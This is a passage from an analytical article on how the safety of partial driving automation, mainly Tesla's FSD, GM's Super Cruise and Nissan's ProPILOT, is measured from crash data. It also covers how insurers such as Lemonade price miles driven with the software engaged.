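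The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla. But Tesla points out that many crashes, including an estimated 32% of injury crashes, are never reported to the police, which would make the national rate too low. This underreporting could offset part of the mismatch, though tow-away crashes are probably reported more often than minor ones.

Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* reviews the November 2025 claims and concludes that none of them hold up. This seems right about the multiples in the headlines. The road-by-road data are more informative, and Tesla itself has described their main limitations to regulators. The company's public safety page, however, calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

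In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they criticize the severity mismatch, the comparison with older cars and the five-second window. They also point out that a crash violent enough to destroy a car's communications may be missing from Tesla's count. If the same share of crashes is missing in both modes, both rates fall but their ratio stays the same, whereas a larger share missing in one mode biases the comparison. The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated the claims or requested the underlying data, and urged it to make companies disclose miles driven, road type and operating conditions. With that information, outsiders could at least repeat the calculation in the table above for every manufacturer.

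Tesla has also used the averages in Europe. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes an email in which a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those estimates were based on American data and on the assumption that a Tesla running FSD would replace every vehicle. They therefore combined the effect of the software with the effects of a newer car and a different owner.

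Some of the criticism has the opposite weakness. Carrier Management (2026), which carried the Reuters investigation, reported that seven former Tesla data labelers, who had reviewed video from the cars, would not trust FSD to drive them. "We have all seen it fail," one said. Their accounts show that dangerous errors happen, but labelers whose job included watching recordings of failures could not know how many uneventful miles the cars drove between failures.

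### More miles in the city

A single crash rate for all roads can mislead even when the comparison group is sound, because a growing share of FSD miles is driven off the highway. That share rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2024 to 38% in October 2025, while the off-highway share of manual miles stayed at about 55%. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the FSD share in Tesla's safety reports continued to rise, from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026.

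If the crash rates on and off the highway had stayed at their 2025 levels, the move from 36% to 42% would have raised the overall FSD rate by about 7%. A similar shift may have affected Tesla's older Autopilot series. InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* reported one crash per 7.08 million miles in the third quarter of 2024. A year later, according to Hareyan, it was one per 6.36 million, an 11% increase in the crash rate. The software could have become worse, or drivers could have used it on harder roads.

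Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, interprets the recent trend as a decline in safety. It counts 950 airbag crashes in Tesla's filings with NHTSA for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. City crashes grew faster than highway crashes, as one would expect if city driving also grew faster. Motorhead says crashes also grew faster than total mileage. If so, R_on has risen, and the change in road mix is probably too small to explain a large rise. Its headline claims that FSD has become less safe than humans, but supporting that claim requires a manual crash rate for the same roads, which the filings do not contain.

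### How many miles are enough

Crashes are rare enough that chance can produce large differences between rates. FSD's rate of major collisions on highways was 17% higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the 2024 figure came from only 29 crashes and the 2025 figure from 142. The uncertainty in a ratio of two crash rates depends almost entirely on the number of crashes. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error is approximately

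√(1/29 + 1/142) = 0.20

which gives a 95% confidence interval from 22% lower to 75% higher. The data are compatible with a real improvement, a serious deterioration or no change.

The same formula shows how many miles a comparison needs. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the logarithm of the rate ratio should be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Suppose that automation lowers the crash rate by 10%, as in Goodall's average, and that there is unlimited manual driving to compare it with. The number of crashes required with the system on is then

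(2.8 / ln 0.9)² ≈ 706

Tesla's manual highway rate in 2025 was 21.3 major collisions per 100 million miles, so a 10% lower rate would be 19.2. Collecting 706 crashes at that rate would take about 3.7 billion highway miles. Detecting a halved crash rate would take only about 16 crashes, or 150 million miles. Tesla therefore has more than enough data to show that its FSD and manual highway rates differ. More miles would reduce the margin of error but not the confounding.

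If manual drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, detecting a 10% reduction would take 78 billion miles of driving. Goodall cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that 100 test cars would have to drive nonstop for 12.5 years just to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatal crash rate was no worse than the national average.

New markets start with very little data. EVwire examined Tesla's claim that FSD is 4.1 times safer than manual driving in Europe. On highways, FSD cars had 3 collisions in 65.5 million kilometers; at the manual rate, they would have had about 16. The 95% interval for the true highway advantage runs from less than twofold to 25-fold. Adjusting the overall 4.1 figure for the mix of roads lowers it to between 3.1 and 3.4, without accounting for chance.

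One way around the shortage is to count more common events that often precede crashes. Tesla recorded 37,287 activations of automatic emergency braking on highways with FSD engaged, compared with 142 major collisions. But a large drop in emergency braking doesn't always come with a large drop in major collisions. On local access roads, emergency braking was 84% less common with FSD, the largest reduction on any class of road, while major collisions were only 40% less common, the smallest reduction. FSD might prevent many situations that trigger emergency braking without preventing the most serious crashes.

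The software changes while analysts wait for more crashes. FSD drove 1.2 billion highway miles in the first ten months of 2025, and at that pace, 3.7 billion miles would take about two and a half years. Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024 and began moving to version 14 around October 2025. Unless use grows very quickly, an analyst looking for a 10% effect on highways has to pool several versions, and the result is an average across systems that most owners no longer drive.

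## Comparing cars with and without the system

Tesla's crash rates with the system on and off are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to use it. A fleet comparison avoids this problem by comparing cars that have a system with similar cars that lack it, counting every mile and every crash whether or not the system was engaged. If a driver switches the automation off for a difficult merge and then crashes, the crash still counts toward the equipped cars' crash rate.

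This design measures the effect of equipment, which is the change in risk from having a system available, rather than the effect of use, which is the change in risk from having it engaged. An insurer pricing a car, or a regulator deciding whether to require a feature, mostly needs the effect of equipment because it includes side effects that an on/off comparison would miss. For example, if owning the system encourages people to set off on long drives while tired, the effect of equipment includes the crashes they have after switching it off. But someone who wants to know whether the automation drives safely needs the effect of use, which this design can hide even when it is large.

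### How occasional use hides an effect

Suppose that using a system cuts crashes by 30% and that drivers engage it for 20% of their miles. If those miles are as dangerous as the rest, the fleet shows a cut of only

0.20 × 30% = 6%

This dilution is usually worse in practice, because people use partial automation mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. If the 20% of miles driven with the system engaged were all on interstates, they would account for about 8% of crashes, and the fleet's crashes would fall by about 2%.

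An analyst who knows how much people use the system can reverse the calculation, since 6% divided by 0.20 is 30%. But the division also multiplies the margin of error and any bias by five. A fleet estimate of 6%, give or take 5 percentage points, becomes an effect of use somewhere between 5% and 55%. A 2% difference that came from the buyers would appear as a 10% benefit of the system.

The best usage data come from Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads while a camera monitors their face. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues) followed 2,642 Cadillacs with the system for 14 months. Drivers never engaged it in 28% of the cars that went on a freeway. Across the fleet, they engaged it for 18% of the distance driven on compatible freeways and about 7%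 of all miles. A system that cut crashes by 30% while in use would therefore lower this fleet's crash rate by about 5% on those freeways and by 2% or less overall.

Use also varies widely between owners. Among cars whose drivers used Super Cruise at least once, 46% had it on for at most a tenth of their freeway distance, while 14% had it on for more than half. Use may have grown since then. In April 2026, GM reported that more than half of Super Cruise drivers use it every week, but that figure leaves out owners who never use it.

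### Nissan Rogues on fast and slow roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have both compared cars with and without partial automation. In 2021, HLDI compared insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% less frequent for Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. IIHS (2024) points out that the claims data do not include the type of road, so low-speed scrapes could hide any benefit on freeways.

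HLDI's results for BMWs show how easily researchers comparing fleets can attribute a benefit to the wrong feature. Property damage claims were 13% lower with emergency braking, and 25% lower with emergency braking plus adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Cicchino later learned that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which may explain the extra reduction. The better system used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

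Cicchino, a researcher at the IIHS, looked for benefits that might not have shown up in the claims data. She used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and kept only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the one in front, and crashes in which a car left its lane unintentionally. She measured exposure using odometer readings, which HLDI had converted into average miles per day and multiplied by the number of days the car was insured.

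She then fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that allows them to vary more than pure chance would. In simplified form, it is

log(expected crashes) = log(miles) + a + b × system + other terms

The exposure term, log(miles), has a coefficient fixed at 1, so doubling the miles doubles the expected crashes. The other terms adjust for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender. "System" is 1 for cars with partial automation and 0 for the comparison cars, so e^b is the rate ratio, the crash rate of cars with the system divided by that of the comparison cars. A ratio of 0.74 means that cars with the system have 26% fewer crashes per mile.

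The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the relevant crash avoidance feature, which is emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for lane departures. The 95% intervals are in parentheses.

| Cars and crash type | Freeways | Roads limited to 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
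| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Judging by freeways alone, ProPILOT seems to prevent about a quarter of both types of crash, which is already suspiciously large. If owners used it for 20% of their freeway miles, and those miles were as risky as the others, it could cut total freeway crashes by at most 20%, even if it prevented every crash while engaged.

The slow roads are a negative control, a setting where the system should have little or no effect. Drivers seldom use partial automation on local streets, and below 37 mph ProPILOT's lane centering works only when there is a car ahead to follow. If ProPILOT had produced the freeway result, the ratio on slow roads should have been close to 1, but the gap in rear-end crashes was even larger there. The control isn't perfect, because ProPILOT can still follow another car at low speed, but occasional use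 could hardly prevent 43% of crashes. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain most of the difference.

Dividing one ratio by the other to remove that factor gives 0.74 / 0.57 = 1.30, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.0. An estimate of 1.30 would mean that ProPILOT increased rear-end crashes on freeways by 30%, but the interval also includes no effect. The division also assumes that both groups drove the same proportion of their miles on fast roads.

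Cicchino had only total miles for each group, so she could not check whether people who buy ProPILOT do more of their driving on freeways. If they do, her method makes their freeway crash rate look too high and their slow-road rate too low. If freeways made up 30% of the comparison cars' miles and 36% of the ProPILOT cars' miles, that would be enough to explain why the two ratios differ. It would not explain why both ratios are below 1, and the ProPILOT cars would still have about 38% fewer rear-end crashes on either kind of road.

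Headlights may account for some of the gap in lane departures. Rogues of those years came with headlights that the IIHS rated either poor or acceptable, and Nissan's marketing materials suggest that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the acceptable ones. The reduction in lane departures on freeways was indeed larger in the dark, with a rate ratio of 0.57. But other IIHS research found that acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15% compared with poor ones. Headlights should matter even less for rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has taillights. Another possible explanation is that people who pay extra for driver assistance are more careful than others of the same age and gender, which the regression cannot adjust for.

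For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant difference in lane-departure crashes on freeways or slow roads, in daylight or in the dark. She left out rear-end crashes because of the mismatched braking systems. The interval for freeways is wide, running from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more. If a system cut lane-departure crashes by 30% while it was on, and was on for 20% of freeway miles, the overall reduction would be 6% (a ratio of 0.94), which this study could not have distinguished from no effect.

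Cicchino also acknowledges that crash counts were small and that both systems were early designs. She fairly concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, went further and called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The data do not establish that, because these studies would probably have missed a modest benefit or harm.

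### Crashes that stand in for miles

Quasi-induced exposure is a way to compare fleets without knowing how far they drove. It replaces miles with a count of control crashes, which are crashes of a type the system cannot affect. The usual choice is being struck from behind, which depends mostly on how much time a car spends in traffic and very little on its own driver or software. If one group of cars is struck from behind twice as many times as another, the analyst assumes it had twice the exposure.

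*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), a GM-funded study by the University of Michigan and GM, used this method. It compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs that had the same emergency braking, lane keeping and blind-spot alerts but no Super Cruise. Police reports from 12 states included 276 relevant crashes on roads where the system works, and only 18 of them involved a car with Super Cruise. The raw counts for one type of crash are below.

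| | With Super Cruise | Without Super Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswiped a car going the same way | 8 | 77 |
| Struck from behind | 7 | 108 |

If Super Cruise made no difference, the ratio of sideswipes to control crashes should be about the same in both columns. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the odds ratio:

(8 / 7) / (77 / 108) = 1.60

A value above 1 means more sideswipes than expected among the equipped cars. A regression that adjusts for the driver's age, gender and other factors raises the estimate to 1.85, but with so few crashes the 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 5.44. For rear-end crashes in which the Cadillac hit the car ahead, the odds ratio was 0.60, with an interval from 0.11 to 3.21.

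Leslie and colleagues also used a different control, sideswipes on roads where Super Cruise does not work, and the odds ratio for sideswipes fell to 1.07. The cars with Super Cruise therefore seem to have had more sideswipes on all kinds of road, which points to the drivers or chance as the cause. This check works like Cicchino's use of slow roads, except that here it suggests the system did not cause an apparent harm.

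The study calculates how many crashes would be needed to detect a safety effect. Suppose Super Cruise prevents 20% of relevant crashes while engaged, and a quarter of the fleet has it. If drivers used it all the time, 562 crashes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they used it for only 20% of their miles, the reduction in equipped cars' relevant crashes over all their driving would fall to 4%, and the same chance of detection would require 14,542 crashes. Cutting use to a fifth multiplies the data needed by about 25 because the number of crashes required grows with the inverse square of the effect.

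### Why emergency braking is easier to evaluate

The same method has produced precise estimates for automatic emergency braking. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from NHTSA and carmakers. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking had 49.1% fewer rear-end crashes than cars without it (95% interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury.

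The narrow interval accounts for chance but not for error from a badly chosen control crash. *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (PARTS, 2025) tested the method, quasi-induced exposure, against actual mileage. Odometer readings collected at dealer visits and transmitted by the cars gave an estimate that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 50%. Quasi-induced exposure gave 48% for the same vehicles. For systems that keep a car in its lane, the estimated reductions were 13% from mileage and 15% from quasi-induced exposure. But the interval for the 13% estimate ran from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction, so the agreement is little evidence that the method is accurate for these systems.

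The mileage data also provided a check on the control crash. Cars with emergency braking were struck from behind 6% less often per mile than cars without it, although the rates should have been equal. The reason is unclear, and a second version of the analysis gave an interval that included zero. An error of this size barely changes the estimate for emergency braking. If the true rate ratio is 0.50, dividing by 0.94 gives 0.53, so the method reports a 47% reduction instead of 50%. But if partial automation lowers a fleet's crashes by 6%, the same error would hide the effect, because 0.94 / 0.94 = 1.

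Emergency braking is easier to study for other reasons too. Most drivers leave it on all the time, so comparing cars with and without it comes close to measuring the effect of using it. It also acts in one recognizable kind of crash and prevents about half of those crashes. By the formula used earlier for Tesla's mileage, again assuming an unlimited comparison group, detecting a 49% reduction takes about 17 crashes among the equipped cars, while detecting a 6% reduction takes about 2,000. By comparison, the Rogues with ProPILOT in Cicchino's study had 69 lane departures on freeways.

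Partial automation also has fewer crashes left to prevent, because the cars that have it nearly always have emergency braking and lane departure prevention too. Cicchino estimates that only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. Crash avoidance features already prevent some of these, and drivers often leave the automation off.

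Lane-keeping features fall in between, since many drivers turn them off. In the PARTS injury study, cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle road departures than cars with neither. The reduction was 4.4% for cars that also had lane centering, the continuous steering used in partial automation. For crashes with at least a moderate injury, the reductions were 9.2% without lane centering and 10.6% with it. The intervals overlap in both cases, so lane centering had no detectable extra benefit. The partnership did not know how often drivers used lane centering, so these results are weak evidence of how well it steers.

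In 2026, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, UMTRI, published another study with GM, covering about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. It found that emergency braking reduced rear-end injury crashes by 57% and lane keeping reduced road-departure injury crashes by 14%. Both results are broadly similar to those from PARTS. The estimates for pedestrian braking differ much more, with a 35% reduction in injury crashes for GM's system and 8.5% across the nine manufacturers in PARTS. GM's system may be better than average, or the two fleets may differ in ways that the control crash does not capture.

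### Adding usage data to a fleet comparison

A study could address dilution by recording whether the system was on, not just whether the car had it. Leslie and colleagues tried this on a small scale with Super Cruise. GM had records of whether the system was on around the time of eight relevant crashes, and it was on, or had just been on, in one of them. Drivers used it for 18% of their distance on compatible freeways, so one or two such crashes would be expected if it had no effect. Eight crashes are too few to show whether it had one, because even if Super Cruise made no difference, there would be a one-in-five chance that none of the eight involved it.

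The main difficulty is that cars without the system have no engaged miles to compare, and more data would not change that. If an analyst counts only engaged crashes for the equipped cars but keeps all their control crashes, their estimated exposure is too high and the system looks safer than it is. Counting only the control crashes that happened while the system was engaged would understate how far the cars drove with it on, because drivers prefer to use Super Cruise in light traffic, where there are fewer cars to hit them from behind.

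LeBlanc and colleagues had both usage data and a comparison fleet of 1,196 Cadillacs without Super Cruise, but too few crashes to compare, so they looked at hard braking instead. Under matched driving conditions, it was 1.7 times as likely when Super Cruise was off. In a second study, described in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues compared trips by the same car over the same stretch of road and found 37% less hard braking with the system on in typical traffic. This comparison is stricter than most, but it is still between driving with the system on and driving with it off, and a driver may switch it off because the car ahead has started to behave erratically.

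Neither study recorded an automatic crash notification while Super Cruise was engaged, over a total of about 4.5 million miles. At the rate of major collisions that Tesla reports for manual highway driving, there would be about one such crash over that distance on average, with a 38% chance of none. A third study, of 10,000 newer cars, was planned.

PARTS has the opposite problem, with data on many crashes but no record of whether the features were in use. Its 2025 mileage study listed measuring miles driven with features engaged as a key refinement for future work. More than a year later, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) still had no data on whether drivers had turned a feature on or whether it was active in the crash. The partnership could therefore report that cars with emergency braking were overrepresented in rear-end crashes on curves and on icy or snowy roads, but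 not whether the systems had failed to act or had braked when the tires lacked the grip to stop the car.

Even a simple record of which owners ever use partial automation would help. The 28% of Super Cruise cars whose drivers never engaged it could serve as a negative control within the equipped fleet. If these cars had fewer crashes than similar cars without the system, the software could not be the reason. This comparison would separate the effect of the car and its equipment from the effect of use better than headlight ratings and speed limits can. It would still be imperfect, because people who ignore a feature they paid for may drive differently from those who use it every day.

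## How insurers price miles driven by software

Most car insurers lack the usage records that the fleet studies needed, but they still have to price coverage for cars with partial automation, and probably will for a long time. *Carriers urged to match AV spending to adoption* (Cueto, 2026) reports a forecast by the actuarial firm Milliman that Level 4 and 5 cars will make up less than 3% of insured vehicles in the United States by 2035. In the rest, a person will still do at least some of the driving.

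An insurer that covers the driver and the car under one policy pays for a crash whichever of them caused it, so it can base the premium on their combined claims costs in each driving mode. Automation still makes the usual pricing data harder to interpret.

### From claims to a premium

Insurers often predict claims with a Poisson regression. The model treats claims as rare, independent events, and each characteristic of the driver, the car or the place multiplies the expected number by some factor:

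expected claims = T × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …)

T is exposure, in weeks of cover or in miles. The x's are facts known when the policy starts, such as engine size. The z's are telematics measurements, such as how often the driver sped or braked harshly. The insurer estimates the coefficients from past claims, then multiplies the expected number of claims by the average cost of a claim to get a premium before expenses.

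Masello, Sheehan and colleagues, in *Predictive Modeling for Driver Insurance Premium Calculation using Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, fitted this model to 354 drivers of commercial vans in Ireland, who had 62 at-fault claims in two years. Dashcams in the vans warned drivers about tailgating, inattention or changing lanes without signaling, but did not control the van. Drivers with more lane-departure warnings had more claims. The coefficient was 0.00094 per warning, so 100 extra warnings in a week would multiply expected claims by exp(0.094), or about 1.10. Inattention warnings and serious speeding also predicted claims, though less clearly. Harsh braking did not predict them reliably, and harsh acceleration was associated with fewer claims, which the researchers attribute to the skill of professional drivers.

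Warnings from an assistance system can reveal something about the driver, but the evidence is thin. The researchers copied each driver's claims onto every week of that driver's data, which produced 12,528 rows and makes the results look more certain than 62 claims can justify. Adding the warnings, along with data on roads, traffic and weather, improved the probabilities from one of the machine-learning models they tried, but did not make that model better at ranking drivers with claims above drivers without.

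The unit of exposure also affects the price per kilometer. Under the Poisson model, a week of insurance cost €5.60 for a driver with past claims who covered 664 km, and €2.56 for a claim-free driver who covered 192 km. The driver with past claims paid less per kilometer, about 0.8 cents compared with 1.3, because the model measures exposure in weeks and adds only a little for distance.

### How far to trust a driver's own record

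A driver's past claims also affect the price, but claims are so rare that a few years of them say little. Actuaries therefore blend the driver's own rate with the average rate, using a credibility weight Z:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the driver's exposure so far. The constant k is the variance that chance produces in one unit of exposure, divided by the variance of drivers' true rates. If drivers' true rates differ a lot, k is small and a driver's own record gains weight faster.

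Suppose drivers average 0.05 claims a year and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the credibility constant is k = 0.05 / 0.05² = 20 years. A driver with five claim-free years gets a credibility weight of Z = 5 / (5 + 20) = 0.2, and the estimate falls only from 0.05 to 0.04 claims a year. Telematics appeals to insurers partly because a month of driving can contain dozens of speeding and braking events, while five years may contain no claims.

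### Scoring someone who isn't driving

Masello and colleagues count any deceleration above 6 m/s² as harsh braking. In a car with partial automation, that definition would attribute the software's braking to the driver. The reason for braking also matters. Emergency braking that rescues a distracted driver is a sign of a risky driver, but automatic braking for a shadow gives the insurer no information about the driver. A driver who brakes hard because the software failed to detect a stopped truck is supervising correctly, yet gets a worse score.

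Smooth driving can also be misleading. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (Lee, Badescu and Lin, 2026) compared motorway trips that the same man drove normally and while acting drowsy. The normal trip had 41 accelerometer readings beyond a simple braking threshold and the drowsy trip had 31, so the drowsy trip looked safer. It looked more dangerous only in the most extreme readings, of which it had seven and the normal trip had none. If software did the braking, a supervisor's drowsiness might not show up in the acceleration data until the software made a dangerous error.

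Tesla weights its Safety Score by miles driven with the automation off so that drivers aren't blamed for the automation's braking, according to Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*. The score therefore measures how the owner drives without the automation, but not how well she supervises it. If she uses the automation for 90% of her miles, her score depends on the other 10%, which may be the hardest.

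Claims histories have the opposite problem because they mix the two modes. Odom (2025) describes prior driving history as a universally accepted primary factor in underwriting in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, a paper for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC). But a clean record built mostly with the software engaged reflects both the driver and the software. If the owner then buys a car without automation, her record still reflects the software's contribution.

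### One update for the whole fleet

Even a long record of the same person in the same car can go out of date when the software is updated. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that credibility theory assumes a fairly stable risk, whereas each software release changes it abruptly.

Jang calculated credibility weights for Waymo's driverless cars in four cities, using 648 reported crashes over about 116 million miles. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.59 overall. Even with 47 million miles, Phoenix's own record got a weight of only 0.46, and blending it with the overall rate gives an estimate of 4.37. Austin, with 7 million miles, got a weight of 0.12. These weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles for its own record to get half the weight. If an insurer counted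 only the miles since the latest software release, the count would restart at zero with each release. If versions differed about as much as cities do, each new version would need another 56 million miles for its record to get half the weight.

Discarding all the old data would be wasteful, since a new version usually resembles the last one. Jang's fuller model uses data from each version to help estimate the crash rates of the others. It estimates that crash rates vary much more between versions than between cities, with standard deviations of 1.02 and 0.38 on a logarithmic scale. The version estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that the most common version crashed about 14 and 16 times as often per mile as the other two. Jang derived the mileage from Waymo's published totals and each city's share of them, so the result may mostly reflect which version drove the most miles. Outdated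 records are a problem even if this estimate is wrong.

Ordinary telematics discounts are slow to respond to software updates. One common method that Cappelletti describes uses twelve months of driving data to set the discount for the next six months. Tesla went from version 13 of its software to version 14 in about ten months, so much of the data on miles driven by software could come from a version that the car no longer runs.

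Shared software also weakens the basic protection of an insurance pool, which is that one customer's crash has nothing to do with another's. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 cars and expects 500 claims a year. If crashes are independent, the standard deviation is √500, or about 22 claims, which is 4.5% of the total. Now suppose that all the cars run the same software, and that an update can move every car's claim rate up or down together, with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation of the total becomes

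√(500 + (0.2 × 500)²) ≈ 102

or 20% of the expected claims. With a million cars, independent crashes would vary by less than half a percent, but the shared variation would still be 20%. Adding more cars with the same software does not reduce it, though adding other makes does.

An insurer can limit this concentration only if it knows which software its customers' cars run. The American insurers' association APCIA (2026) lists the ability to identify a vehicle's driving systems and software among its guiding principles. The risk is greatest for an insurer that covers a single make. New York regulators rejected a filing by Tesla's insurance company because it limited coverage to Teslas, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026). They objected to the eligibility rule, but the portfolio would also have depended heavily on one company's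 software updates.

### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade launched its policy for Tesla drivers in January 2026. Carrier Management reported that Tesla gives the insurer data that separates miles driven with the software engaged from miles driven manually. Lemonade (2026) said its models also factor in the software version and sensor precision.

Customers pay Lemonade a base rate plus a few cents for each mile, and half as much for each mile with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. Suppose a customer drives 1,000 miles in a month, 600 of them engaged, and the prices are 6 cents for a manual mile and 3 cents for an engaged one. The mileage charge is

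400 × $0.06 + 600 × $0.03 = $24 + $18 = $42

instead of $60. The discount does not apply to the base rate. If that is $50, the whole bill falls from $110 to $92, or by 16%.

Tesla's own insurance takes up to 10% off certain parts of the premium, with the full discount going to owners who use the system for at least half their miles. On the same $110 bill, Tesla's discount would save at most $11, compared with $18 from Lemonade's. Electrek calls Lemonade's discount five times as big, but the two percentages apply to different amounts.

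Lemonade bases its 50% discount on Tesla's safety data. On a page explaining the policy, it reasons that miles driven by the software are twice as safe as manual ones and should therefore cost half as much. It cites Tesla's figures of 52% fewer crashes overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere, but applies the same discount on every road.

A flat discount can still be right on average. Tesla's 2025 data showed 61% fewer major collisions per mile with the system engaged, but 49% fewer after matching for road type. The second figure is a better estimate of what the software contributes. The first is more useful to an insurer that charges the same price on every road, because engaged miles are driven on safer roads and cost the insurer less partly for that reason. Neither figure measures the cost of claims, though. Major collisions exclude the scrapes and cracked bumpers that make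 up many claims, and Teslas are expensive to repair. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) cites an average Tesla premium of about $4,149 a year, compared with $2,513 for all vehicles.

### Why half price does not mean twice as safe

Lemonade handles claims the same way whether or not the software was engaged, so it can price correctly without estimating how safe the software would be on its own.

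Insurers can price two systems the same even if one's software is much less safe on its own. Systems A and B from the first section both have one crash per million miles with a supervisor. Suppose their owners have two crashes per million miles when driving by hand. If the crashes are equally severe, an engaged mile in either car costs the insurer half as much as a manual one, and both owners deserve a 50% discount. But without a supervisor, System A would crash 50 times as often as its owner does by hand, and System B five times as often.

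Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, told Reuters, in an interview quoted by Electrek, that the discount reflects the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology, but not that technology driving by itself". The company's marketing does not make this distinction.

The discount is also weak evidence that the pair is safer. Carrier Management called Lemonade's move an endorsement of Elon Musk's safety claims, but noted that it was unclear what data the insurer had. Lemonade says it based the discount on Tesla's data, so citing the discount as support for that data is circular. Lemonade stands to lose money if the data are wrong, which gives the discount some weight as evidence, but a company may also accept thin margins to attract customers. The size of a discount does not show whether a policy is cheap, since the customer in the example would pay the same $42 with no discount if every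 mile cost 4.2 cents.

Lemonade's own claims will eventually provide better evidence. If it insured 10,000 Teslas that each drove 600 miles a month with the software engaged, they would cover 60 million engaged miles in ten months. At the rate Tesla reported for 2025, they would have about 12 major collisions over that distance, fewer than the 16 or so needed to detect even a halving of the crash rate. Tesla might also have released the next major version of the software by then. Minor claims would accumulate faster and could provide evidence about total cost sooner.

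Lemonade has since expanded its Tesla discount. EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* lists Indiana among the early states and describes the discount as a bet on fewer or less severe claims. Lemonade added Colorado in June and Missouri in September. In October, it extended the policy to older Teslas that run V14 Lite, a version of the software. Tesla's road-by-road crash rates with the system engaged came only from cars with newer hardware, so they are a poor guide to the risk of these older cars.

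Although Lemonade promised further cuts as the software improved, PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) still reported a discount of about 50% in late October. The software version may affect individual quotes, but it has not visibly changed the advertised discount.

### Insurers that wait or ignore the mode

Other insurers want more evidence first. NAMIC holds that insurers need credible loss data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they can rate automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). To price the current software with its current users, an insurer needs all of these except the causation data, which it would need to forecast the effect of an update or to recover a payment from the manufacturer.

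Recamara reports that traditional insurers have largely charged the same for Tesla miles whether or not the system is on. The same seems to hold in Finland, where the transport agency announced in November 2026 that it had recognized the Dutch approval of Tesla's system. A 2026 Moottori headline, *Vakuutusyhtiötä ei kiinnosta, onko sinulla Teslan uusi järjestelmä käytössä*, translates roughly as "The insurance company doesn't care whether you have Tesla's new system on".

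An insurer can reasonably ignore whether the driver or the software is in control if its customers don't switch insurers. It sees the total claim rate, which already includes any benefit from the software, and can adjust its prices for each car model as claims come in. If customers use the software for 60% of their miles on average, and claims cost 6 cents per manual mile and 3 cents per software mile, a flat price of 4.2 cents per mile covers the claims.

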